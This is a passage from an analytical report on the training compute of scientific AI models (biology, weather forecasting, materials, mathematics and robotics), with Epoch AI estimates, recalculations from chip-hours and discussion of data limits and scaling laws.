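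Based on compute alone, AlphaFold 3 would have stayed below the threshold. ESMFold2 would exceed it if regulators counted the compute used to train its language model, but the order's definition didn't mention pretrained components.

Training compute is also a poor guide to what a biology model has learned. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. As a result, the model's predictions for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, although the team warns that further training could restore the ability to make such predictions. By contrast, 38 of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey were trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Most models in the survey have at most a few billion parameters, and a model of that size can learn from virus sequences with far less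 than 1e23 FLOP.

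## Weather and materials models

Conventional weather forecasting solves the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers. Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched and then surpassed it in global forecasts up to 15 days ahead. A trained network can produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip. The table gives Epoch AI's training compute estimates for the main models.

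| Model | Developer | Date | Forecast | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetNet | Google | Mar 2020 | Rain over the United States, next 8 hours | 9.5e18 |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia and partners | Feb 2022 | Single global forecast | 3.5e20 |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | Jul 2023 | Single global forecast | 4.0e22 |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | Nov 2023 | Single global forecast | 2.1e22 |
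| GenCast | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Range of global forecasts | 8.2e20 |
| FGN | Google DeepMind | Jun 2025 | Range of global forecasts | 9.6e21 |

The training compute of weather models grew about 13-fold a year from MetNet to Pangu-Weather, then fell by a factor of almost 50 with GenCast. Growth from MetNet to FGN averaged 3.8-fold a year, which is close to the rate for all notable models, although no part of the series grew at that pace.

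### How a weather model steps forward

The global models are trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (called a reanalysis) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF ran a physics-based forecasting model through past decades and corrected it with measurements made at the time, which gives estimates for the whole atmosphere, including places where nobody was measuring.

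Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a network that learned from 39 years of this record. It divides the globe into about a million grid points, at most 28 kilometres apart, with 227 values such as temperature and wind at each. From two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, it predicts the change over the next six hours:

state at t + 6 h = state at t + f(state at t, state at t − 6 h)

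The network produces a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, using each prediction as the next input. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and ERA5, at first over one step and later over up to 12, so that the network also learns to limit errors that build up.

If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, a model trained on squared error minimizes its expected error by forecasting a blurred average of the two. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a diffusion model, like those that generate images. Running it several times from different random noise produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows what might happen and how likely each outcome is.

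FGN produces its ensembles faster. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, feed 32 random numbers into the network, which then needs one pass per step where a diffusion model needs many. During training the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of each true value y, and training reduces

½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

The first part penalises both forecasts for their errors. The second rewards them for differing, so they spread out when the weather is hard to predict.

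### Better forecasts from smaller runs

Google DeepMind compared its models on hundreds of targets, each a combination of a weather variable, a height and a time ahead.

| Model | Compared with | Share of targets on which it did better |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | HRES, ECMWF's conventional single forecast | 90.3% of 1,380 |
| GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | 99.2% of 252 |
| GenCast | ENS, ECMWF's conventional ensemble | 97.4% of 1,320 |
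| GenCast | An ensemble made with GraphCast | 99.6% |
| FGN | GenCast | 99.9% |

According to Epoch AI, GraphCast used about half as much training compute as Pangu-Weather, and GenCast used 1/26 as much as GraphCast. FGN used more than GenCast but less than half as much as GraphCast. Each new model was more accurate than the one before, although Pangu-Weather, the first of the four, used the most compute.

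GraphCast's scores benefit from blurring its forecasts, which models based on physical equations don't do. When Lam and colleagues blurred both forecasts by the best amount for each, GraphCast's share of wins over HRES fell only slightly, to 88.0%. GenCast's win over GraphCast is less informative because GraphCast was not designed for ensembles. Price and colleagues had to disturb its starting conditions to create an ensemble, which beat ENS on only 27% of targets.

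FGN's gains came from a better method and larger scale. A version with one network of GenCast's size, trained only on single steps, beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets, with an average improvement of 2.7%. Training on longer sequences raised the average improvement to 4%. The full system, which used four larger networks and shorter time steps, reached 6.5%.

#### Counting the runs on the same basis

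The estimates rest on different assumptions, which exaggerates part of the decline. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.75e14 FLOP per second:

32 chips × 28 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.75e14 = 2.1e22 FLOP

This equals Epoch AI's figure, so the estimate seems to assume that the chips ran at full speed throughout. Huawei reported training four networks for Pangu-Weather, each for 16 days on 192 V100 chips, and Epoch AI's figure matches 30% utilisation of those chips over that time.

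FGN's figure probably covers only part of the system. Alet and colleagues trained each of its four networks for 490 chip-days on a mixture of two TPU types. The listed total implies 25–49% utilisation if it covers one network, but only 6–12% if it covers all four. The next table applies 30% utilisation to every complete system. GenCast trained for about five days on 32 fifth-generation TPUs. Its estimate is a range because these TPUs come in a slower and a faster version.

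| Model | Chip-days | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) | Total at 30% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 12,288 | 4.0e22 | 4.0e22 |
| GraphCast | 896 | 2.1e22 | 6.4e21 |
| GenCast | 160 | 8.2e20 | 0.8e21 to 1.9e21 |
| FGN | 1,960 | 9.6e21 | 2.3e22 to 4.7e22 |

GraphCast and GenCast produced better forecasts than Pangu-Weather with less training compute. FGN used about as much compute as Pangu-Weather and at least 12 times as much as GenCast.

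Even 30% of peak speed is probably too high for GraphCast. It is a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh, and its chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured GraphCast at about 1% of peak speed on H100 chips. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) put GraphCast's training compute at around 1e21 FLOP, a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure.

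Subramanian and colleagues trained a fairly standard transformer with 204 million parameters that forecast about as well as GraphCast. Training used only 6e19 FLOP and took about six hours on 32 A100 chips.

### One planet's record

ERA5 contains around 350,000 hourly states from 1979 to 2022. With the 71 variables that Subramanian and colleagues used, each state has 74 million values, so the whole record has about 26 trillion. That is more than the number of tokens used to train Llama 3.1-405B, but weather is very similar at neighboring locations and from one hour to the next. The record also grows by only about 2% a year.

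Subramanian and colleagues trained networks of many sizes with budgets from 6e16 to 6e19 FLOP. For a budget of C, the best number of parameters N and of training examples S, counting repeats, followed

N ∝ C^0.584, S ∝ C^0.431

The record grows by about 2.3% a year. If models were trained on each hour only once, compute could grow by about 5% a year (a factor of 1.023^(1 ÷ 0.431)).

Developers can repeat the data, but with diminishing returns. Subramanian and colleagues used their scaling law to plan two larger runs. One used 3e20 FLOP and went through the data about six times, and the other used 2.25e21 FLOP and went through it about 14 times. Both ended with higher errors than the law predicted. The larger network, with 1.24 billion parameters, had begun to memorise its training data. Stronger measures against memorisation narrowed the gap between training and test error, but the network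 still did not reach the predicted accuracy.

FGN shows that this limit isn't absolute. It trained on ERA5 for 532,000 steps of 64 examples, or about 34 million examples drawn from roughly 57,000 six-hourly states. That is about 600 passes through the data, yet FGN set a new record for accuracy. Each of its networks has only 180 million parameters, which leaves less room for memorising, and the random inputs may also help. Alet and colleagues still had to reduce the weight of some variables to control overfitting as they enlarged the network.

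Yu and colleagues compared five weather models and concluded that extra compute should go mainly into more training data, not larger networks. Ten times as much data cut the error 3.2-fold for Aurora, a Microsoft model, and 2.3-fold for GraphCast. These results are consistent with the data limit because the study measured data as the amount processed during training, and according to Subramanian and colleagues, the runs used at most 1e18 FLOP and stopped before the end of the first pass, when each additional step still used new weather data.

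Both studies mostly measure errors six hours ahead, while users care about the coming days. Extra compute also improved ten-day forecasts in the runs by Subramanian and colleagues, but the gains began to level off at the largest compute budgets. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) fits scaling laws separately for different forecast lengths and variables.

Training at finer resolution also takes more compute, because halving the distance between grid points quadruples their number, and the work per example grows at least as fast. However, ECMWF calculated ERA5 at a spacing of 0.28 degrees, slightly coarser than the 0.25-degree grid these models already use. Finer detail has to come from other sources, such as the analyses behind ECMWF's more recent forecasts, and those cover far fewer years. Training FGN took less compute because more than 90% of the steps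 used a one-degree grid, which has about a sixteenth as many points as the 0.25-degree grid.

#### Larger models and daily forecasting

Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, and Microsoft broadened its training data to include other simulations of weather and climate. The model can also predict air pollution and ocean waves. Epoch AI does not list Aurora, but Microsoft reported pretraining it for about two and a half weeks on 32 A100 chips, which gives 4.5e21 FLOP assuming 30% utilisation. Aurora therefore has more parameters than Pangu-Weather but probably used less training compute. Other researchers have built weather and climate models with around 100 billion parameters. Subramanian and colleagues advise testing how a model scales on the available data before training one that large.

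The systems in daily use are much smaller. ECMWF began running its own model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based forecasts in February 2025, and the version that Yu and colleagues describe has 255 million parameters. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model adapted from GraphCast. Google offers GenCast's forecasts under the name WeatherNext Gen and retrains the model each year on recent ECMWF analyses. These models still need a conventional, physics-based system to combine the latest measurements into the complete state of the atmosphere that they start from.

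### Learning the energy of atoms

Chemists and materials scientists also rely on expensive simulations. Density functional theory (DFT) is a method from quantum mechanics that calculates how electrons behave around a given arrangement of atoms, and from that the arrangement's energy. Its cost grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number means eight times the work. A neural network can learn to predict the energy from finished DFT calculations at a cost that grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. The force on an atom then follows from how the energy changes when the atom moves:

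force on atom i = −∂E ÷ ∂rᵢ

where E is the energy and rᵢ is the atom's position. With the forces, a program can let the atoms settle into a stable arrangement or follow their motion over time.

Google DeepMind used such predictions in GNoME (2023) to search for new crystals, starting from about 69,000 known materials. In each round, the network selected promising candidates, DFT calculations gave their energies, and the results were added to the training data for the next round. The search found 2.2 million structures that appeared stable when compared with previously known materials, and about 380,000 of these remained stable when also compared with one another. Prediction error fell as a power law with the amount of training data.

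Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model that generates crystal structures directly, starting from random atoms. Microsoft trained it on about 608,000 crystals with up to 20 atoms in the repeating unit. Epoch AI's list gives no compute figure for GNoME or MatterGen.

#### UMA

Meta trained its UMA models on a far larger collection, which combined five datasets covering materials, molecules, catalysts, molecular crystals and porous solids (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025, *UMA*). It contains 459 million training examples and more than 30 billion atoms. Each calculation gives one energy and three force components per atom, so the data include over 90 billion force values.

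Wood and colleagues found a scaling law in runs of 1e18 to 1e20 FLOP and used it to plan the largest model, UMA-L, for a budget of around 1e22. The law pointed to about 700 million parameters. A rough count confirms the size of the run. Each training step covered 44,000 atoms, and the network processed up to 30 neighbours for each atom. If every parameter applies once to each pair of neighbours, pretraining took

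6 × 7e8 parameters × 44,000 atoms × 30 neighbours × 2.58e6 steps = 1.4e22 FLOP

Pretraining took 3,200 chip-days on H100s. At 30% utilisation, that would be 8e22 FLOP, almost six times the operation count. Graph networks for atoms seem to use chips as inefficiently as those for weather, so estimates from chip-hours alone are likely to be too high in both fields.

Limited data also constrained UMA's training. Wood and colleagues stopped after two to three passes through the data because further repetition led to overfitting. Training on all five datasets together helped, since large networks trained on only one often overfitted sooner. But UMA-L did worse than expected on a test with unusual metal alloys. All the model sizes did well on a popular test of crystal stability, so Wood and colleagues doubt that larger models would score higher on it.

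A March 2026 update improved the smallest model instead, with more data and changes to its design and training. The updated model, UMA-S-1.2, uses 6 million parameters for any one structure, compared with 50 million for the medium model. It predicts the energies of unfamiliar molecules more accurately than the medium model (an error of 44 thousandths of an electronvolt versus 60), but it is still worse at catalysts.

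### Simulation as a data cost

The training data for these models took more compute to produce than the models took to train. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, describe UMA's source of molecules, a set of more than 140 million DFT calculations that took billions of CPU core-hours. If a core sustains 1e10 FLOP per second, which is an assumption, two billion core-hours come to

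2e9 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e10 = 7.2e22 FLOP

The density functional theory (DFT) calculations for OMol25 took about five times as much compute as UMA-L's pretraining, and OMol25 is only one of the model's five training datasets. The comparison is rough because DFT needs high-precision arithmetic on ordinary processors, while UMA-L's pretraining used 16-bit arithmetic on AI chips. Each calculation took at least 14 core-hours on average, so producing a training set ten times larger would be a major computing project.

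Training compute totals usually leave out the computation used to produce the training data. This seems right for most of that computation, because other groups can reuse the results. *Zatom-2* (2026), for example, uses a million examples from UMA's materials dataset, OMat24, which contains about 118 million calculations. Similarly, all developers of weather models can use ERA5, which ECMWF produced with its own forecasting model.

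GNoME is closer to AlphaGo Zero's self-play, because its network selected which crystals to simulate next. Some of those simulations might therefore count as training compute under the rule that Erben and colleagues proposed. But the results describe real physics regardless of which network selected the crystals, so they are at least as reusable as a library of Go games.

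## Mathematics systems

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, published in October 2022, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 7.1e20 FLOP, slightly less than that of the weather model GenCast. Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics and science released three months earlier, used 2.7e24 FLOP, about 3,800 times as much. DeepMind trained AlphaTensor from scratch for one kind of problem, while Google built Minerva from an existing large language model. Google DeepMind and others later used both approaches.

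| System | Date | Starting point | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | Jun 2022 | PaLM | 2.7e24 |
| AlphaTensor | Oct 2022 | Untrained network | 7.1e20 |
| FunSearch | Dec 2023 | Codey, a code model from the PaLM 2 family | 3.9e23 |
| AlphaGeometry | Jan 2024 | Untrained network | No estimate |
| AlphaProof | Jul 2024 | Pretrained language model | No estimate |
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Gemini 2.0 models | No estimate |

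AlphaTensor is the only one of these systems that Epoch AI labels as a mathematics model, so a growth rate for the domain can't be calculated from Epoch AI's list.

### Search for one kind of problem

The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 49. Finding such methods is equivalent to splitting a three-dimensional table of numbers T, which describes the matrix product, into as few simple pieces as possible:

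T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

Each piece comes from three vectors and costs one multiplication, so R is the number of multiplications in the finished method.

AlphaTensor treats this as a single-player game. The game starts with the table T, and each move picks three vectors and subtracts their outer product from what is left. It ends when every entry is zero, and each move loses a point. AlphaTensor learned through a version of AlphaZero's self-play and tree search, and from artificial examples with known answers. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

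As with AlphaGo Zero, the listed compute seems to leave out the games. DeepMind trained the network for about a week on 64 TPU v3 cores, or 32 chips. At 30% utilisation that gives

32 chips × 7 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.23e14 × 0.3 = 7.1e20 FLOP

which equals Epoch AI's figure. Another 1,600 TPU v4 devices played the games. If each was a single chip at 30% utilisation, playing took about 8e22 FLOP, more than 100 times the listed total.

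AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. A conventional program derives everything it can from the given diagram. If that doesn't reach the theorem, a small language model suggests an addition, such as the midpoint of a line, and the program tries again. Google DeepMind trained the language model on 100 million artificial examples and no human proofs. To make the examples, it generated random diagrams, derived facts about them and worked backwards to find which additions each proof needed. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Its language model has about 150 million parameters, about 1/3,600 as many as PaLM.

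AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method and writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind used a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and each proof that passed the check became training data.

AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes, but others took up to three days. During that time, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the contest problems that it had generated.

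### Search with a language model

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. PaLM accounts for about 2.5e24 of Minerva's 2.7e24 FLOP, so the further training added roughly 2e23, less than a tenth of the total but almost 300 times AlphaTensor's listed compute. This training raised the score on MATH, a test of competition problems for school students, from 8.8% to 33.6%. The score rose to 50.3% when Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and Google took the most common answer. Minerva had no way to check its work, and some of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

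FunSearch adds the missing check on the language model's output, and it has the model write programs instead of answers. Each prompt includes some of the best programs so far and requests a better one. FunSearch then runs the new program, scores it and keeps it if it scores well. Most suggestions are useless, but reliable scoring filters them out. The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three values in each dimension such that no three lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous best of 496.

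Google DeepMind did not change the parameters of FunSearch's language model, Codey, during the search, so all of FunSearch's training compute should come from Codey's earlier training. Epoch AI estimates FunSearch's training compute at 3.9e23 FLOP, a nineteenth of its figure for PaLM 2. Codey may be based on a smaller PaLM 2 model, or the estimate may have a different basis.

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models and edits whole programs rather than single functions. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved it on about a fifth. One improvement was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method needs 49, and AlphaTensor had beaten that only in arithmetic modulo 2. For this result, the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote ran long numerical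 searches, so the language model used only part of the compute.

Google has not published the training compute for Gemini 2.0. The earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained with an estimated 1.6e25 FLOP, more than 20,000 times as much as AlphaTensor. Google would have trained Gemini anyway, so this gap doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's approach is less efficient. AlphaEvolve also shortened Gemini's training by 1% by speeding up a calculation used in it.

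### General models and open problems

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's olympiad problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described it as a general reasoning system not tailored to the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. The same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. Google DeepMind also reached gold that month, using a version of Gemini instead of AlphaProof.

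Work on unsolved research problems at first needed more human help. For its *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI gave a set of research problems to versions of a model that was still in training. Staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, passed on experts' comments and chose the best of several attempts.

OpenAI's later releases in 2026 also came from models under development. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), from August, presents results in fields such as geometry, group theory and coding theory. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, produced them during routine evaluation. Astra may not be the only model with this ability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the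 results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access. This was an easier test than Astra's, because OpenAI had already identified problems that a model could solve.

In September a newer internal model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof passed a check in Lean.

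The largest release came from the same internal model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from 6 October. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented three more discoveries, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain computing problems are.

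All of this points to general models. OpenAI calls the model behind the September and October results an internal frontier model and plans to release it. It hasn't said how much of the training was in mathematics, so the model may have been trained extensively in it.

OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute either. The only clue is the training start date, which OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives as 28 August, four days before the company set the model to work on the Millennium problems. A site like Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, as it stood in December 2025, could supply about 6e25 FLOP in four days, which is more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra's total but only an eighth of Grok 4's. OpenAI may have used a larger site, or it may have started from a pretrained model, which seems more likely given how capable the new model was by 1 September. In that case, most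 of its training compute would come from the earlier model's training.

### Training compute and compute per problem

DeepMind trained AlphaTensor on the same matrix sizes for which it wanted multiplication methods, and the methods the network found during training were the intended result. A general model's training compute is shared across all its uses, and answering each new problem takes further compute. OpenAI has been more open about the compute used to generate answers than about the compute used for training.

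In the Navier–Stokes effort, around 10,000 agents worked at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof after about 88 hours. They generated approximately 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups, moved agents from other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. The company also switched to a further trained version of the model during the effort. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

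An average October result took far less, about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Even at 20 million tokens each, all 4,000 attempts would have used 80 billion tokens, fewer than the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, so the next table assumes a trillion active parameters and the usual two operations per parameter per token. For the September effort, it uses the price that Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* from GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million tokens.

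| Effort | Tokens generated | Compute (FLOP) | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One October result | 1 to 20 million | 2e18 to 4e19 | $100 to $1,000 |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 130 billion | 2.6e23 | $6.5 million |
| All problems tried in September | 300 billion | 6e23 | $15 million |

On this assumption, the Navier–Stokes proof took almost as much compute as training GPT-3 and about 1/1,900 as much as training Grok 4. The true amount could easily be several times higher or lower. The model may have fewer than a trillion active parameters, which would lower the estimate, but the count also excludes the compute used to read prompts, web pages and other agents' messages. The price is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

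Sources disagree about the cost of the August results. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI下一代模型Astra* (2026), the tokens for all ten results together cost about $2,000 at the public prices of an older model, whereas Willison gives a cost of just under $2,000 for each result.

Neither figure includes the problems on which the model failed. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged such failures in August but didn't say how many there were. In the October release, about 234 of 4,000 problems were fully solved, or one in 17. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000 once failures are included. That is still a tiny fraction of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4.

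### Why mathematics reached the frontier and weather did not

A computer can check a proof in Lean without a human solution to compare it with. A model can therefore practise on any number of problems and learn from the proofs that pass, as a Go program learns from games whose winner is determined by the rules. In *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, 2024), a discussion among Lean users on the day OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, Jason Rute compared OpenAI's method with existing theorem provers, which also combined search with reinforcement learning.

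Weather forecasts, like mathematical answers, are easy to check, but only after the weather has happened. New weather outcomes arrive one at a time, and more compute can't speed that up, whereas it does let a mathematics system practice more.

Board games also have automatic checking, but their training runs stayed below 1e24 FLOP on any count, so checking can't be the whole explanation. Mathematics also benefits from general text. Language models learn definitions, arguments and methods from textbooks, papers and computer code during pretraining, and making some of that usable in Minerva took little extra training. General text doesn't help a weather model much, because its inputs are millions of temperatures, winds and pressures.

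Spreading the training cost across many uses matters at least as much. A company can sell a general reasoning model to programmers and office workers, and mathematicians benefit from the same training run. Google DeepMind would have had to recover the cost of a weather model that large from its value for forecasting alone.

Checking proofs is not always automatic. The 2025 olympiad model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and its developers told Scientific American that one of them had graded its answers on an internal test himself. They had also let the model work on each problem for hours instead of minutes, which brought surprising gains. Translating proofs into Lean was still a large obstacle then. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could translate a proof of a Millennium problem in less than a day, so developers can now check far more of what their models write.

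No leading developer has published how much of its frontier training compute goes into mathematics. The share could be substantial in the largest runs, because developers use mathematics problems heavily in reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, reinforcement learning may have taken as much compute as pretraining.

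## Robotics and autonomous driving models

A robot model turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Epoch AI gives training compute for seven notable models labeled as robotics, and the largest used about two million times as much compute as the smallest. One of the seven, Nvidia's Eagle 2, is a general model for images and text. The table shows the other six.

| System | Date | Task | Main training method | Training compute (FLOP) |
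|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | Dec 2019 | Navigation in simulated buildings | Simulation | 7.8e20 |
| Gato | May 2022 | Games, conversation, robot arm | Imitation | 4.0e21 |
| Swift | Aug 2023 | Drone racing | Simulation | 5.3e16 |
| Octo | May 2024 | Robot arms | Imitation | 5.8e20 |
| OpenVLA | Jun 2024 | Robot arms | Pretrained model, then imitation | 1.1e23 |
| RDT-1B | Oct 2024 | Two-armed robots | Imitation | 4.1e22 |

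These figures show no steady growth. Swift, a drone that beat human champions, took about a ninth of the training compute that AlexNet had needed eleven years earlier. Octo took less compute than DD-PPO. Much of the spread comes from differences in how developers trained these systems.

### Simulation, imitation and pretrained models

A robot can practise by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. DD-PPO trained a virtual robot to navigate digital copies of buildings by rewarding it for approaching a target point. Swift learned to race in a simulator before it flew a real drone. Its control network is tiny because its input is a short list of numbers, such as the drone's speed and the position of the next gate, instead of whole images. Simulation is less reliable for handling objects. The way a shirt folds or a lid sticks to its jar is hard to calculate, so skills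 learned in a simulator may fail on real objects.

In imitation learning, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and a network learns to predict the person's next command. One such network, Octo, has only 93 million parameters and learned from 800,000 recorded episodes, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

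OpenVLA learned from similar recordings, but it started from a network that could already interpret images and text. Such a system is called a vision-language-action model. *OpenVLA* (2024) explains how a language model can output movements. Each command to the arm consists of seven numbers, and the system sorts each number *a* into one of 256 bins:

bin = 256 × (a − a₁) ÷ (a₉₉ − a₁), rounded down

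Here a₁ and a₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that number in the training data. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme movements from stretching the scale. The developers then reassigned the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary to the bins, so the model predicted movements the same way it had predicted words.

Starting from a pretrained model helped. Octo and another small model trained from scratch often reached for the wrong object, especially when several were in view. RT-2-X, a Google vision-language-action model with 55 billion parameters, did much better. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, had a success rate 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X across 29 tasks. It was trained on 970,000 episodes, compared with 350,000 for RT-2-X, and its data was cleaned more carefully. RT-2-X still did better on tasks that depended on concepts from the web.

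### Where OpenVLA's compute went

Most of OpenVLA's training compute is inherited. The model combines the language model Llama 2-7B with two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, and Epoch AI has a separate figure for each. The robot training took 21,500 hours on A100 chips, which peak at 3.12e14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation that gives

21,500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12e14 × 0.4 = 9.7e21 FLOP

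| Part | Learned from | Training compute (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Text | 8.4e22 | 79% |
| DINOv2 | Images | 7.4e21 | 7% |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 4.9e21 | 5% |
| Robot training | Recorded robot movements | 9.7e21 | 9% |

The parts add up to 1.06e23 FLOP, which rounds to Epoch AI's total. An intermediate stage that trained the language model to use the encoders' output used only about a million examples, so it adds little compute. Even if the A100s had run at full speed throughout, robot training would make up only a fifth of the total.

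From DD-PPO to OpenVLA, total training compute grew about threefold a year, or 1.8-fold a year counting only OpenVLA's robot training. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference shows how much of the apparent growth came from training on text.

The robot dataset was also small for a run of this size. Developers usually train language models on one or two passes through their data, whereas OpenVLA's training took 27 passes through its episodes, and its performance on real robots kept improving with more passes. Adapting the finished model to a new task takes very little compute. A method that changes 1.4% of the parameters takes 10 to 15 hours on a single A100, or at most about 7e18 FLOP.

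### Newer robot models

Physical Intelligence, a California start-up, kept the same approach for its π models. The latest with a published design, π0.7, dates from April 2026. It joins Google's Gemma 3 language model, in the version with 4 billion parameters, to an "action expert" of 860 million parameters that generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Google trained that version of Gemma on about 4 trillion tokens, so the inherited part is roughly

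6 × 4e9 × 4e12 = 9.6e22 FLOP

or little more than OpenVLA inherited from Llama two years earlier. Over the same period, compute for the largest language models grew much faster. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model matched specialists fine-tuned for single tasks. It also got a new type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry recordings from that robot.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that a new frontier model seldom leads directly to a better robot, because small models already understand commands and recognise objects well enough. It adds that this could change if frontier models learn to control robots themselves or to improve how robots are trained. Google DeepMind has the closest link between frontier models and robotics, since it built Gemini Robotics (2025) on Gemini 2.0, but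 it has not published the robot model's training compute.

Nvidia has tried to replace some of the recorded demonstrations used to train its GR00T models, which control humanoid robots. Nvidia's *R²D²* describes a method in which a video-generating world model turns a few real demonstrations into many artificial ones. Nvidia used these to develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, instead of spending months collecting data by hand. The model's design also mattered. When Nvidia trained the old and new architectures from scratch on a simulated test of following instructions, the old one succeeded 52.8% of the time and the new one 93.2%.

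#### Training from scratch on human movements

Generalist AI, another American start-up, builds its GEN models without a pretrained language model at the core. Its data come mostly from people who wear recording devices on their hands while they work in homes, warehouses and factories. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of such data. After further training on a particular kind of task, the model's error in predicting movements followed

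error = (D_c ÷ D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants fitted for each kind of task. Model size mattered as well. Networks with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion continued to improve.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, pretrained on more than half a million hours of data. None of this data came from robots, so Generalist then trained the model on about one hour of robot data for each task. In Generalist's tests on three tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a network without pretraining. More data was only one of the changes, since GEN-1 also used new training methods and learned from its own attempts.

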